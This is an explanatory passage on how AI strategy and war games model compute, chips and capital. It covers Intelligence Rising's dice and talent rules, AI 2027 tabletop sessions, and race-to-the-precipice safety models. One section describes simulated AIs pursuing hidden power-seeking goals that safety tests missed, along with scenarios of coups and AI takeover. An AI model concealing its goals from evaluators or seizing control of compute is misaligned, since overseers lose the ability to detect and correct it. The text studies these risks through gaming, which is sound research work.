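# Compute, chips and capital as limited resources in AI strategy games

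## What do compute, chips and capital mean in an AI strategy game?

In AI strategy games, people play AI companies, governments and other powerful actors to explore how the development of advanced AI might go. These games descend from war games, which began in Prussia in the late 18th century. In July 2017, researchers from two British institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, tried out an early version of what became Intelligence Rising, one of the best documented AI strategy games. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 sessions of the game held between September 2020 and July 2024. The game is meant to explore plausible futures and to make players aware of the catastrophic risks of advanced AI.

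Players in many AI strategy games have limited resources. Compute is the computing power available to a player. Chips are the hardware that supplies it. Capital is the money a player can spend, whether from revenue, investors, loans or the state.

### From money to compute

An AI company that wants more compute needs capital to order chips or rent them from a cloud provider. Somebody has to install the chips in a data center, a building with electricity, cooling and fast network connections, before the company can use them. Each of these steps takes time.

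A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measure the size of a job, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a machine. An advanced chip, in this context, is a processor that performs a huge number of these operations in parallel, such as Nvidia's H200. Memory holds the AI model and its data close to the processor, which sits idle when it has to wait for memory. Chip fabrication is the manufacture of circuits on silicon wafers. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and most of those factories are in Taiwan. Data-center power is the electricity, usually measured in megawatts, that runs the chips and their cooling equipment.

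Once the chips are running, the company must decide what to run on them. Experiments are small computations that test an idea. A training run is a long computation that produces or improves an AI model and occupies many chips for weeks or months. Safety research uses compute to find out how a model behaves and how to keep it from doing harm. Deployment means running the finished model, either for customers or for the company's own work. Deployment to customers brings in revenue, which adds to the company's capital and can buy more chips.

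In one scenario of *Power Budget*, a browser game from gentic.news, the player designs a computer cluster that can train a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That model has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 15.6 trillion fragments of text. The game uses a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per fragment, which gives a total of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP).

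In an illustration with round figures, a chip costs $30,000 and its share of the building, network and power connection costs another $30,000, so $600 million buys a player 10,000 working chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory but achieves 40% of that in practice, so the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finishes the training run in about 110 days. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site draws 15 megawatts.

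If the local grid can deliver only 10 megawatts, a third of the chips stand idle, the run takes 165 days, and buying more chips doesn't shorten it. If there is enough power but the player assigns half the chips to paying customers, the run takes 220 days. The first delay comes from a bottleneck and the second from the player's choice, and a game with only one number for compute may have trouble representing the difference.

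### The parts of a game

Each player or team has a role, with goals and usually some starting resources. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the introductory slides for Intelligence Rising players, lists the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet as roles. Lux Capital's *No Man's Land*, a game about AI and American defense procurement, has eight roles: five heads of AI companies, a congressional liaison, a budget director and a defense official.

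A turn is one round of decisions and stands for a fixed stretch of time in the game world, though the length varies widely between games. A turn represents two years in the game CSER describes in *Intelligence Rising*. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes an exercise based on the forecast AI 2027 in which each half-hour turn covered a few months. Turn length affects how many turns players must wait for new hardware. A data center that takes 18 months to build fits within a single two-year turn but takes six turns if each lasts three months.

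Within a turn, players negotiate and then choose actions, such as hiring researchers, lobbying a government or hacking a rival. Teams in Intelligence Rising get two actions per round, at least one of them public, and also assign their research staff to projects. These teams commit without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator, also called a game master, then decides the results of all the actions and tells the players how the world has changed. The facilitator can be a person, a team or an AI system.

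Dice add luck to the game, and in the Intelligence Rising slides, a 5 or a 6 on a six-sided die is a success. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an earlier version in which players roll one die for each unit of "talent" (AI researchers) they assign to a project. If we assume, for this example, that one success is enough to complete the project, the chance of completing it with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. One die gives 33%, two give 56%, three give 70% and six give 91%. Each additional unit of talent raises the chance, but by less than the one before.

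Tokens are counters that a player holds and assigns to different uses, as with units of talent. (This sense is unrelated to the "token" of language models, which is a fragment of text.) A budget is the total money or points a player can spend. Designers can change the opening totals between sessions. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay on games for large groups, counts this among the attractions of the format and describes game masters adjusting starting conditions and numeric variables, and even adding random events during play.

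### Who decides what happens

The games differ most in how much the rules fix in advance and how much they leave to somebody's judgment.

Free role-play relies on judgment for nearly everything. The Cambridge project ran this way for its first two years, letting players choose their own roles and try any action they could think of. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes then depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", meaning one person's picture of how AI and politics work. This is a serious weakness when handling resources. If a player announces the purchase of a million chips, the facilitator has to know whether anyone could make that many and remember three turns later that the player owns them. Some exercises need less of this bookkeeping because they concentrate on a single decision. For example, RAND, the American research organization, runs a series in which participants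 act as senior national security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis.

In structured tabletop games, more of this is set out in written rules. A 2019 workshop in Oxford turned the free role-play into the first tabletop Intelligence Rising, with four teams, numerical scores for money and several kinds of power, and a technology tree, which is a chart of the discoveries that players must make before they can attempt others. According to CSER, fixed rules made sessions more consistent and required less expertise from the facilitator. The facilitator still narrates the results, and a session played with cards and dice still takes four to five hours, as Axios reported in *Seeing the future of AI*. In practice, free and structured play overlap. The AI 2027 exercise uses dice to decide what values the AI character starts with, and the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and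 governance advertises it as "a structured role-play" in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, but most of what happens still depends on people acting out their roles.

An AI system can also facilitate the game. In Contrary Sim's *Contrary Research Retreat*, five teams submit their decisions privately, and an AI game master processes them all at once and narrates the result, without dice. Such a game can still include numbers. The role sheet in Contrary Sim's *Prometheus AI* is for a safety-focused company that is short of funds, and it starts the team with a score of 75 for "alignment quality", roughly how well its AI does what people intend. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article on the US Central Intelligence Agency's website, describes a system that uses language models to run open-ended war games. According to the article, earlier automation mostly served quantitative games in which players pick from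 a set list of moves.

Language models can get the arithmetic wrong when they enforce resource limits in a game. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* had language models play four AI companies and other language models judge the moves. Its earlier judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, struggled with this arithmetic, but it reports that newer models fixed the problem. A human facilitator can make the same kind of mistake, but players at a table are likely to notice when a rival spends the same money twice.

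In a computer game, the code determines every outcome. *Power Budget* gives the player 200 megawatts, $2 billion and 90 days for the training run described above. One sample design fails because it needs 97.7 days, though it uses only 4.8 megawatts and $157 million. The player can't negotiate for more time, and can propose borrowing a rival's cluster only if the programmer anticipated it.

### Why designers make resources scarce

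Avin and colleagues say they limited talent in order to explore "conditions of competition and scarcity" in the resources AI research needs. They add that the resulting tension drives players towards more creative solutions.

Limited resources create an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever a player gives up by choosing something else. In the earlier dice example, a player with six units of talent can put all of them on one project, for a 91% chance of completing it, or three on each of two projects, for a 70% chance each. The split yields more successes on average, 1.4 against 0.9, but it leaves a 30% chance of failing at whichever project mattered more. If one project is a more capable model and the other is the safety work that should accompany it, the player faces a dilemma that unlimited talent would remove, along with most of the game's interest.

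Scarcity also gives players a reason to bargain and compete with each other. In the free role-plays, participants negotiated over funding, talent and hardware, spied on rivals to get their technology, tried to lure researchers away, and interfered with specialized AI hardware. Attention can be scarce too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a limit of two policy actions per turn created an "attention economy", since a government busy with one crisis has to neglect another.

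There is some evidence that limited resources slow AI development in these games when players' own caution does not. Avin and colleagues found that in almost all of the early structured sessions, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the research resources available to them, even after earlier advances had proved risky. There were few sessions and the game was still changing, so this pattern is tentative. If it holds, the supply of resources largely sets the pace of AI development in such a game, and whoever writes the supply rules has a great deal of influence over the ending.

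Game designers make a claim about the world when they choose which resource to make scarce. In 2020 Avin and colleagues rationed researchers in their game. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, a prototype from 2026, rations compute, capital and influence, and does not count researchers separately. Players get ahead by hiring in the first game and by acquiring hardware in the second, but neither result can show which is the real constraint, because the designers chose what would be scarce beforehand.

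### Three ways of counting compute

Having decided to limit compute, a designer has to choose a unit.

| Way of counting | Example | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abstract number | "Compute: 60" | Who is ahead, at a glance | Whether chips, power or money is the bottleneck |
| Tokens | Ten counters to place on projects | How a player divides compute, and every trade or theft | The real size of a unit, and any share smaller than one token |
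| Physical units | 10,000 chips, 15 megawatts | Which link in the chain is holding a player back | How much useful research the hardware yields |

A game's compute units may not correspond to real hardware. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* caps the combined compute of the United States and China at 5,000 "H200 equivalents". This makes sense only as an abstract scale, since 5,000 actual H200s would be half the cluster in the worked example above. The unit also combines chips and electricity, although the designers expect the bottleneck to be electricity in the United States and chips in China. A separate number for how fast each country can add powered capacity captures part of this difference, but a player still cannot own chips that sit idle for lack of power. The designers considered tracking chips and electricity separately but left this out of the prototype.

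More detail also has drawbacks. Avin and colleagues watched players become overwhelmed as their research options multiplied; some picked at random, and others took the first target that seemed good enough. CSER later reported simplifying the technology rules. Four teams that have to track chips, memory, megawatts and dollars could be overwhelmed too, spending the afternoon on accounts with little time left to negotiate. Physical units suit a computer game, where the program does the arithmetic, or an exercise entirely about the supply chain. For a session about diplomacy between governments, a handful of tokens is probably enough, as long as the facilitator can say roughly what a token represents.

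## How do existing games keep account of compute and money?

The first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising, from 2019, did not track compute separately. A team's "talent", its AI researchers, determined how much research it could attempt. The designers later broadened this number to cover data and compute too. Some other games treat compute as a share of a world total, while others mention it only when describing roles and possible actions.

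### Talent, budget and power in Intelligence Rising

Avin and colleagues designed the 2019 version for eight players, two in each of four organizations. Tencent and Alphabet each had a chief executive and a head of the AI lab, and the American and Chinese governments each had a president and a defense chief. Talent belonged to the organization, so its two players had to agree on how to use it, even though their loyalties could differ. Some of the stable alliances in early sessions were between the heads of AI labs.

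Each organization also had four scores: budget for money, hard power for military force, soft power for influence over opinion and law, and cyber power for the ability to hack rivals and resist their attacks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the budget "abstract", so a budget point has no fixed dollar value. Teams drew on these scores for policy actions and used talent for research and development.

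In the undated Intelligence Rising slides for players, a team can spend its budget on hiring talent, strengthening one of its powers or buying influence in the world. The slides list no way to buy a technology directly, so money seems to speed up research only when the team spends it on hiring talent.

Players can then earn the money back through research. New technologies unlock cards with rewards, and the slides show three cards from the first level of language technology. A paper on a general language model adds one unit of talent, presumably because published research attracts researchers. A product that continues a user's text adds one point of budget, and a capability for automated propaganda adds one point of soft power. A company short of money can put its researchers on products for a turn, but it gives up the talent a paper might have added.

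In one online session, Alphabet's player spent part of the opening budget on recruiting researchers, then devoted a round to products to rebuild the budget. Near the end, Alphabet broke an international agreement by pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of what people can do. China responded by using three points of hard power and seven of cyber power to attack the company's headquarters and servers. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent, so it could roll only one die for its attempt at AGI, which failed. Talent was the only research input in the game, so damage to buildings and machines was recorded as a loss of researchers.

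All the teams also share one score. Avin and colleagues added "world chaos" to represent global instability, including the harm that AI does to people outside the deal. The corresponding score in the slides is global stability, and everyone loses if it reaches 0. Suppose, for illustration, that stability starts at 10 and that each new product earns its owner one point of budget but lowers stability by one point. If all four teams release a product every turn, the game ends in the third turn. If one team releases none, the game lasts one turn longer, and that team earns nothing while each rival earns four points.

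Some players bypassed the accounts by proposing products that weren't on any card or by founding new organizations. The facilitator then has to decide how much talent a new organization starts with and whose total it comes from.

### What the dice reward

The earlier dice example assumed that one success completes a project, since the slides don't give the number needed. On that assumption, two dice complete a project 56% of the time and four dice 80% of the time. A team with four units of talent has three ways to divide them between projects A and B:

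| Dice on A and B | Chance of completing A | Chance of completing B | Chance of completing at least one | Average number completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 80% | 0% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 3 and 1 | 70% | 33% | 80% | 1.04 |
| 2 and 2 | 56% | 56% | 80% | 1.11 |

The chance of completing at least one project is the same in every row, because the team always rolls four dice and completes none only if all four fail. Putting more dice on A changes which project is likely to succeed and lowers the average number completed.

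The best way to divide the four dice depends on how much more the team values A than B. An even split is best if A is worth less than 1.5 times as much as B. Putting three dice on A is best between 1.5 and about 3.4 times, and putting all four on A is best above that.

An even split also saves time if the team needs both technologies and neither depends on the other. If the team starts with two dice on each project and puts all four on the remaining one once the first succeeds, it finishes both in 2.0 turns on average. Putting all four dice on one project at a time takes 2.5 turns on average. The game in the slides lasts only four to six rounds, so half a turn matters.

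This changes if a project needs two successes in the same turn. Two dice then complete it 11% of the time and four dice 41% of the time. Splitting four dice evenly between two projects completes 0.22 projects on average, while putting all four on one completes 0.41. A project that needs a minimum amount of compute to work at all is more like this, since half the necessary chips produce much less than half the result. A designer can get players to gamble on one enormous project by raising the number of successes it needs.

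The dice also make poaching attractive. Avin and colleagues let players' actions change how talent is distributed around the world. Suppose two rivals each have four units on a project that needs only one success, and one rival hires a researcher unit away from the other. Its chance of success rises from 80% to 87%, while the other's falls from 80% to 70%. Hiring from outside the game would add the same 7 points but leave the other company at 80%. In a race, poaching is therefore more than twice as valuable as outside hiring, measured by the gap it opens between the two companies.

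Teams can research in public or in private, so a rival may know how much talent a company has without knowing which technologies it is assigned to. Six units of talent could give the company a 91% chance of completing one dangerous technology this turn, or a 33% chance of completing each of six harmless ones. A government that wants to respond before the dice roll has to guess, or use one of its two actions to find out.

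### From talent to research capacity

In later play, a single number called "AI R&D capacity" covered researchers, data and compute. The facilitator could use it to record a large purchase of chips, which the talent score had left out. Combining the three inputs also raised the question of how much capacity should change when only one of them changes, which had not come up with the talent score.

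When a company with a capacity of 6 loses half its chips, its new capacity depends on how the game combines researchers, data and compute. If each contributes 2 points independently, capacity falls to 5. If research needs all three in fixed proportions, capacity falls to 3, because half the researchers have no chips to run their experiments on. If the company rolls one die per point and needs one success, its chance of completing a project is 87% in the first case and 70% in the second.

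The same choice affects how much a company gains from buying hardware. Doubling the chips raises capacity from 6 to 8 if the inputs contribute independently, but leaves it at 6 if the company needs more researchers and data to use them. Neither assumption is obviously wrong, and players can't plan a purchase sensibly unless they know which one the facilitator will use.

The designers also added a separate mechanism for compute after a participant asked for one. Its rules are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it counts chips, how a team acquires compute, or whether compute is still part of the general capacity score once a team has a separate supply. The game's developers shared introductory slides early on but kept many of the other rules private.

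### What 43 sessions suggest about accumulation

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues draws on the experience of the game's three senior facilitators. A specialist in elicitation, a structured way of drawing out what people know, led them through the lessons of the 43 games, almost 200 hours of play. The study covers both the online version, for which testing began in April 2020, and the in-person games, which resumed in 2022. The form of the game stayed largely the same throughout.

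The researchers asked what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how the facilitators' views had changed. One recurring behavior the facilitators reported was that all players try to gather the resources that drive AI progress, such as researchers, compute and data.

The rules encourage this. According to the slides, a team wins if its budget or one of its three powers stays 3 points higher than any other team's for a full turn, so a company that piles up money may simply be trying to win. Talent doesn't count towards this kind of victory, but a team can also win by safely developing AGI, which requires talent.

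Investing in talent early also gains a team more dice than it uses, on average. Suppose that a paper needs one success and adds one unit of talent for the rest of a six-round game. A team that puts one die on the paper in the first round has a one-in-three chance of gaining five more dice, one in each later round, so its average return is 1.67 dice. The average return falls to exactly one die in the third round and to less than one from the fourth round onwards. This calculation leaves out the value of the paper's technology, which may unlock other technologies, and the chance to reinvest the new talent, so the real advantage of investing early is larger.

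According to the slides, a team must also assign all of its talent every turn, so it can choose safer projects but can't leave researchers idle. This may partly explain the earlier observation that players kept pushing technology forward with all the research resources they had. If the rule already applied in the early sessions, the game required some of the effort that looked like determination.

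Axios presented the project's results as support for the fear that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The finding about accumulation is weak evidence for this on its own, because a cautious company would also want researchers and compute, if only to study its models. How players use their resources is better evidence about recklessness than the fact that they accumulate them.

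### Compute as a share of the world's total

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published AI 2027, runs a tabletop exercise in which the players include AI companies, governments and the AIs themselves. In one session, the AIs running in the leading company's data centers made up 20% of the world's AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. Running each copy of an AI takes compute, so a company with half the world's compute can have roughly half the world's AI workers.

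The world of that session had thousands or even millions of groups of AIs with different goals, but the five largest controlled about 90% of the compute, the money and the access to powerful people. The participants could therefore follow those five and treat the rest as background. Counting shares lets players track compute without knowing how many chips exist, and a short list of groups covers nearly all of it.

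A company's share of compute can rise because it builds more or because its rivals lose some. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and the leading company owns 20 of them. If its rivals lose 60 units, its share rises from 20% to 50% without it adding any chips. If its rivals' compute stays the same, it would have to add 60 units to reach 50%. Its power over its rivals is the same in both cases, but its own research is four times as fast in the second. A game that records only the share would treat the two cases alike.

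Compute gave players bargaining power as well as AI workers. One session tested what would happen if China's government took the dangers of AI very seriously and tried to arrange a pause in development. The scenario began about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrived, so China had little time to close the gap in compute. It also had little to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't want to stop. In another session, the American government was the cautious one, and the pause succeeded. The United States had more compute and could propose terms that China was glad to accept. With only one session of each kind, the difference could also be due to the players.

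In the same session, a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, and it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that an AI receives before it starts work. A balance sheet would have listed the company as the owner throughout, although control of its AIs was in dispute. Facilitators who expect a coup or a takeover by AI probably need to record who controls each large block of compute as well as who owns it.

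The other players didn't know at the start which goals the AI had drawn, and the American companies' safety tests didn't reveal that it was seeking power. This secrecy makes compute harder to value, because having more AI workers helps a company only if they are working for it.

### Games without a running balance

Some formats don't need accounts. In decision games, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe them, participants respond to a prompt and explain their choices, usually within one or two hours, and those choices often don't affect what happens next. Participants can decide what a company would do with 100,000 chips without anyone having to track the chips afterwards. Accounts matter once a decision in one turn limits the decisions in the next. For longer games, some designers use a matrix, a table in which the judges weigh each action partly by the resources the player has or commits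 to it.

Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, the game with an AI game master and no dice, covers mid-2026 to mid-2028 in six rounds. After each round, the AI updates each team's four private scores, which run from 0 to 100. The rules for players don't include a balance of compute or money, but both appear in the roles. China's goal is to close its compute gap, and the most safety-focused company is running out of money.

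Players can put amounts in their written actions. One sample action allocates $15 billion to domestic chip factories, and another offers signing bonuses of $10 million to attract three researchers from a rival. At the $60,000 per working chip in the earlier illustration, $15 billion would buy 250,000 chips. The AI game master decides whether a government that has just spent the money on factories can buy the chips as well. It also decides when the company that is short of money goes bankrupt, even though avoiding bankruptcy is part of that team's goal.

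Scores with a fixed maximum are a poor way to represent a stock of chips. A company that doubled its compute every round would have 64 times as much after six rounds, but a score that starts at 50 can double only once. Such scores are better suited to qualities a company either has or lacks, such as public trust, than to quantities that can keep growing.

The game's speed may be a good reason to leave out budgets. Each round, players get 30 seconds for a briefing and then two minutes each for public debate, private talks and writing down their actions. The timed parts of all six rounds total 39 minutes. If four players had to work out what they could afford in two minutes, they would have little time to think about what they wanted. Contrary Research also hides each team's scores from the others until the end, so a team can bluff about its strength in the public debate. A team could also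 bluff about its money, but without a recorded balance it may not know how much it has.

Players in RAND's game Tsunami act as national leaders who must absorb AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The summary of *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents the game as a study of relations between states and lists no resources that players hold. Compute may matter less in a game about how countries absorb AGI than in one about who builds it first.

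It matters more in Breakwater, a later RAND game about the competition between the United States and China. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), players have to consider whether to slow the other side's progress with cyberattacks or military force. The public summary gives no resource rules for this game either, but the game's central question requires a way to decide what an attack destroys and how much time the attacker gains.

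RAND also wants to know how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect players' willingness to take risks, so what a player thinks the rival has matters as much as what the rival really has. If China is 18 months away from AGI but the American team believes China is six months away, the team may attack now when it could have spent a year negotiating. A facilitator can create this situation by keeping one team's figures private and giving the other team an estimate. If both teams see the true figures, this kind of mistake can't happen, and the game will probably look more stable than the real rivalry.

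A player's money can come from another player. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes an early preview of D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame in Berkeley, California, with about 40 players whose roles included OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese government and venture capital. A company in such a game may have to persuade an investor at the same table, and any money it receives has to come out of the investor's account. If the supply of money is fixed, one company's success in raising funds can leave the others short. A product card in Intelligence Rising instead creates a new point of budget without taking it from anyone else, so all the companies can get richer together.

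### Accounts kept by software

In *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek each play the company that made them. Companies have the same three resources as the states that govern them, so a state and a company can directly compare what they have. This simplifies trades and subsidies, but it assumes that a government's compute has the same uses as a company's.

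The simulation also limits communication: each company can send the others messages of at most 500 language-model tokens per turn (a little under 400 English words). Players around a table can talk as long as the clock allows, and a team of three can hold three conversations at once. In the simulation, a company that uses its messages to negotiate a safety agreement has fewer left for a deal about compute. The limit on policy actions in Intelligence Rising has a similar effect, though it restricts what a team can do rather than what it can discuss.

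Software can also enforce several limits at once. In *Power Budget*, the sample design that missed its deadline by about eight days used only 2.4% of the available power and 8% of the money. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster about 9% larger would meet the deadline for roughly $170 million and 5.2 megawatts. The program could immediately show the player that time was the limiting factor and that there was plenty of money for more chips.

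The limits in *Power Budget* apply to a single design. The player doesn't have to save for the next turn, and no rival can take the cluster away. A strategy game needs both the separate limits and a stock that carries over between turns.

### How the games compare

The table leaves out Tsunami, Breakwater and The Endgame because the public descriptions above don't include their resource rules.

| Game | What it counts | Who updates the count | What the resource buys | What rivals can't see |
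|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Talent, later "AI R&D capacity"; budget; hard, soft and cyber power | A facilitator, with dice and cards | Talent gives dice for research; budget buys talent and power | Private research and secret actions |
| AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise | Shares of the world's compute and of its AIs | The people running the session | AI workers and bargaining power | The AI's goals |
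| Contrary Research | Four scores from 0 to 100 per team, with no balance of compute or money | An AI game master | A higher place in the final ranking | Other teams' scores, actions and secret objectives |
| *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* | Compute, capital and influence | Software and language-model judges | Progress for companies and states | Not stated |
| *Power Budget* | Megawatts, dollars and days | The program | A cluster that finishes its training run on time | No rivals in the cluster scenario |

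## How do players divide compute between capabilities, safety and deployment?

Players can use the same chips to train a stronger model, test whether an existing one is dangerous or answer customers' questions, but not all at once.

### The allocation rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models AI companies that divide their compute among these uses. Each company's shares for capability research, safety research and customers add up to 100%, and the starting split is 50%, 5% and 45%. In a game with the same rule, a turn could have five steps:

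1. The facilitator or the program tells each team how much compute it has.
2. Each team divides its compute among the three uses without seeing its rivals' choices.
3. A formula converts each share into progress.
4. The team adds the progress to a running total, or track, for each use.
5. When a track reaches a certain level, the team gets a new model, a lower risk of accidents or money for the next turn.

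The formula in step 3 can include diminishing returns, so that each extra unit of compute adds less than the last. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of compute, so a company needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Half of a company's normal safety progress needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute allocated to safety. Quadrupling the safety share from 5% to 20% therefore makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast.

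Suppose a company with 100 units of compute makes that change. Taking the extra 15 units from capability research slows research by 16%, while taking them from customers removes a third of the compute that earns the company's revenue. The gain in safety is the same either way, so a player's willingness to make the change depends a lot on which track has to shrink.

Diminishing returns favor balanced splits. If progress is the square root of compute, 100 units on one track produce 10 points, while 50 units on each of two tracks produce about 14 in total. A minimum requirement favors concentrating compute on one track, as in the earlier dice example where a project needed two successes in one turn.

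Improving capabilities can also make safety more expensive. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model a company that divides its budget between performance and safety. They allow for a "safety tax", meaning that the same level of safety costs more in a higher-performing system. Suppose that quadrupling a model's performance halves the safety that a given budget achieves. If safety grows with the square root of spending, the company would have to quadruple its safety budget to restore the original level of safety. A player who holds the safety share constant can therefore end up with a less safe AI each turn. In some markets, customers' demand for safety counteracts this. Few people would buy a self-driving car that performs well but isn't safe, so its maker has a commercial reason to pay for both.

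A game that leaves out income from deployment distorts how players divide compute. Gan's companies are rewarded for surviving and for winning a commercial prize at the end, but not for revenue along the way. If they could set their own safety share, they would take compute for safety from customers without losing anything they value. Gan avoids this by fixing the safety share at 5%. A game designer could do the same, but that would remove the decision that many players come to explore.

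### Safety as a share, a set of technologies or a dice roll

When safety gets a continuous share of compute, each unit spent on it reduces the danger. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A share is easy to negotiate because "20% each" is a clear proposal. But players can also cut their share by a unit every turn, and rivals who can't see the allocation won't notice.

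In Intelligence Rising, teams complete safety technologies like any other research project and get no credit for one that is nearly finished. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, it also has to pass a safety check, usually by rolling dice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that several teams often reach this point in the final turn. Each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe. If three teams each have an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all three pass is only 51%.

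The details of these rules determine how much a team loses by leaving safety until the end. Suppose the final check has a 20% chance of success, plus 15 percentage points for each safety technology the team has completed, up to four, and that one success on the dice completes a technology. A team that puts one die on safety in each of six turns completes 2.0 technologies on average and has a 50% chance of passing. A team that ignores safety for five turns and then rolls six dice in the last one completes 1.8 on average and has a 47% chance. Waiting lowers the chance of passing by three percentage points but lets the team use all its dice for capabilities in the first five turns.

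Delaying safety work is much riskier if the danger is present throughout the game. Suppose each of six turns carries a 10% chance of disaster, and finished safety work halves that chance. The total risk is 26% if the team finishes the work before the first turn, 44% if it finishes just before the last, and 47% if it never does the work. A designer can therefore get players to think about safety early by changing when the danger occurs.

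### Two labs with ten units each

An invented example shows why two labs might both choose less safety than they would like. Each lab has 10 units of compute to divide between capabilities and safety. A lab's chance of winning the race is its share of the total compute the two labs put into capabilities. If the winner has put *s* units into safety, the chance that its AI is safe is *s*/(*s* + 2), which is 50% for two units, 67% for four and 80% for eight. A lab gets 1 point for a safe win and 0 for a loss or a disaster.

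If both labs put 4 units into safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 67% chance of being safe if it wins, so it earns 0.33 on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither lab can do better by changing only its own split. Moving to 5 safety units lowers a lab's chance of winning to 45% and raises its chance of being safe to 71%, for an average of 0.325. Moving to 3 gives 0.323. Setting the gain from slightly more safety equal to the loss from slightly less capability gives *s*(*s* + 2) = 4(10 − *s*), which is solved by *s* = 4.

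Both labs would prefer that each put 8 units into safety, because each would still win half the time and the winner would be safer. But either lab can then gain by putting fewer units into safety.

| Safety units, lab A and lab B | A earns | B earns | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 5 and 8 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 26% |
| 5 and 4 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 31% |
| 4 and 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |

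The table's rows show, in order, how an agreement breaks down. Lab A first drops to 5 units, its best reply when Lab B is at 8. Lab B's best reply in whole units is 4, and Lab A then drops to 4 as well. To remove Lab A's incentive to cheat, the penalty for breaking the agreement would have to exceed 0.11, or 0.22 if inspectors catch only half of all cheating.

The example makes two strong assumptions. The first is that capability matters only relative to the rival's, so the labs lose nothing if both slow down, though real customers and patients might. The second is that a lab considers a rival's safe win as bad as a catastrophe. If each lab instead values a rival's safe win half as much as its own, the equilibrium rises to 5.2 safety units and the chance of disaster falls from 33% to 28%. In a game with human players, the goals on the role sheet can have this effect.

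### The race to the precipice

The best-known formal model of this problem is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Its teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. The model also includes a level of "enmity" between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains that at an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster.

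Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.3. With full enmity (1), the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3. At any higher level, the follower could win by cutting its own safety, and even a small chance of a safe win is worth more to it than losing. The chance of disaster is therefore 70%. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 before the follower would rather risk disaster to win than lose. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

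The race is therefore most dangerous when it is close, because a player with no lead would fall behind if it took any safety precautions. If the two players' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster averages 67% with full enmity and 42% with half enmity.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that when rivalry is intense enough, the risk rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that discovers it is about level with a rival gains a reason to cut safety.

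Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argue in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, that this finding depends on two extreme assumptions. One is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In their model, luck also matters, and a "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead improves a team's chances. They find that more decisive races are generally more dangerous, and that openness often makes a less decisive race safer because teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

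Suppose the race in the two-lab example becomes more decisive, so that each lab's chance of winning is proportional to the fourth power of its capability units. A lab with 6 units now beats a lab with 5 about 67% of the time, up from 55%. The labs respond by cutting safety from 4 units to 2, and the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 50%. A facilitator who lets the better-resourced team win every time is also running a highly decisive race, and should expect teams to put less compute into safety than if more were left to chance, for example by rolling dice.

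Emery and colleagues also reject the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When losers' systems can cause one too, the risk rises for plausible settings of their model. Weaker teams cut more corners on safety, and every team is tempted to rely on the safety work of others. In the final turns of Intelligence Rising, one team's unsafe system can also ruin the ending for everybody.

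Emery and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, as a historical case. The physicist Edward Teller feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more calculations and tests first. Emery and colleagues suggest that development took priority partly because the American government didn't know how far Germany's program had got.

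### A minimum safety share

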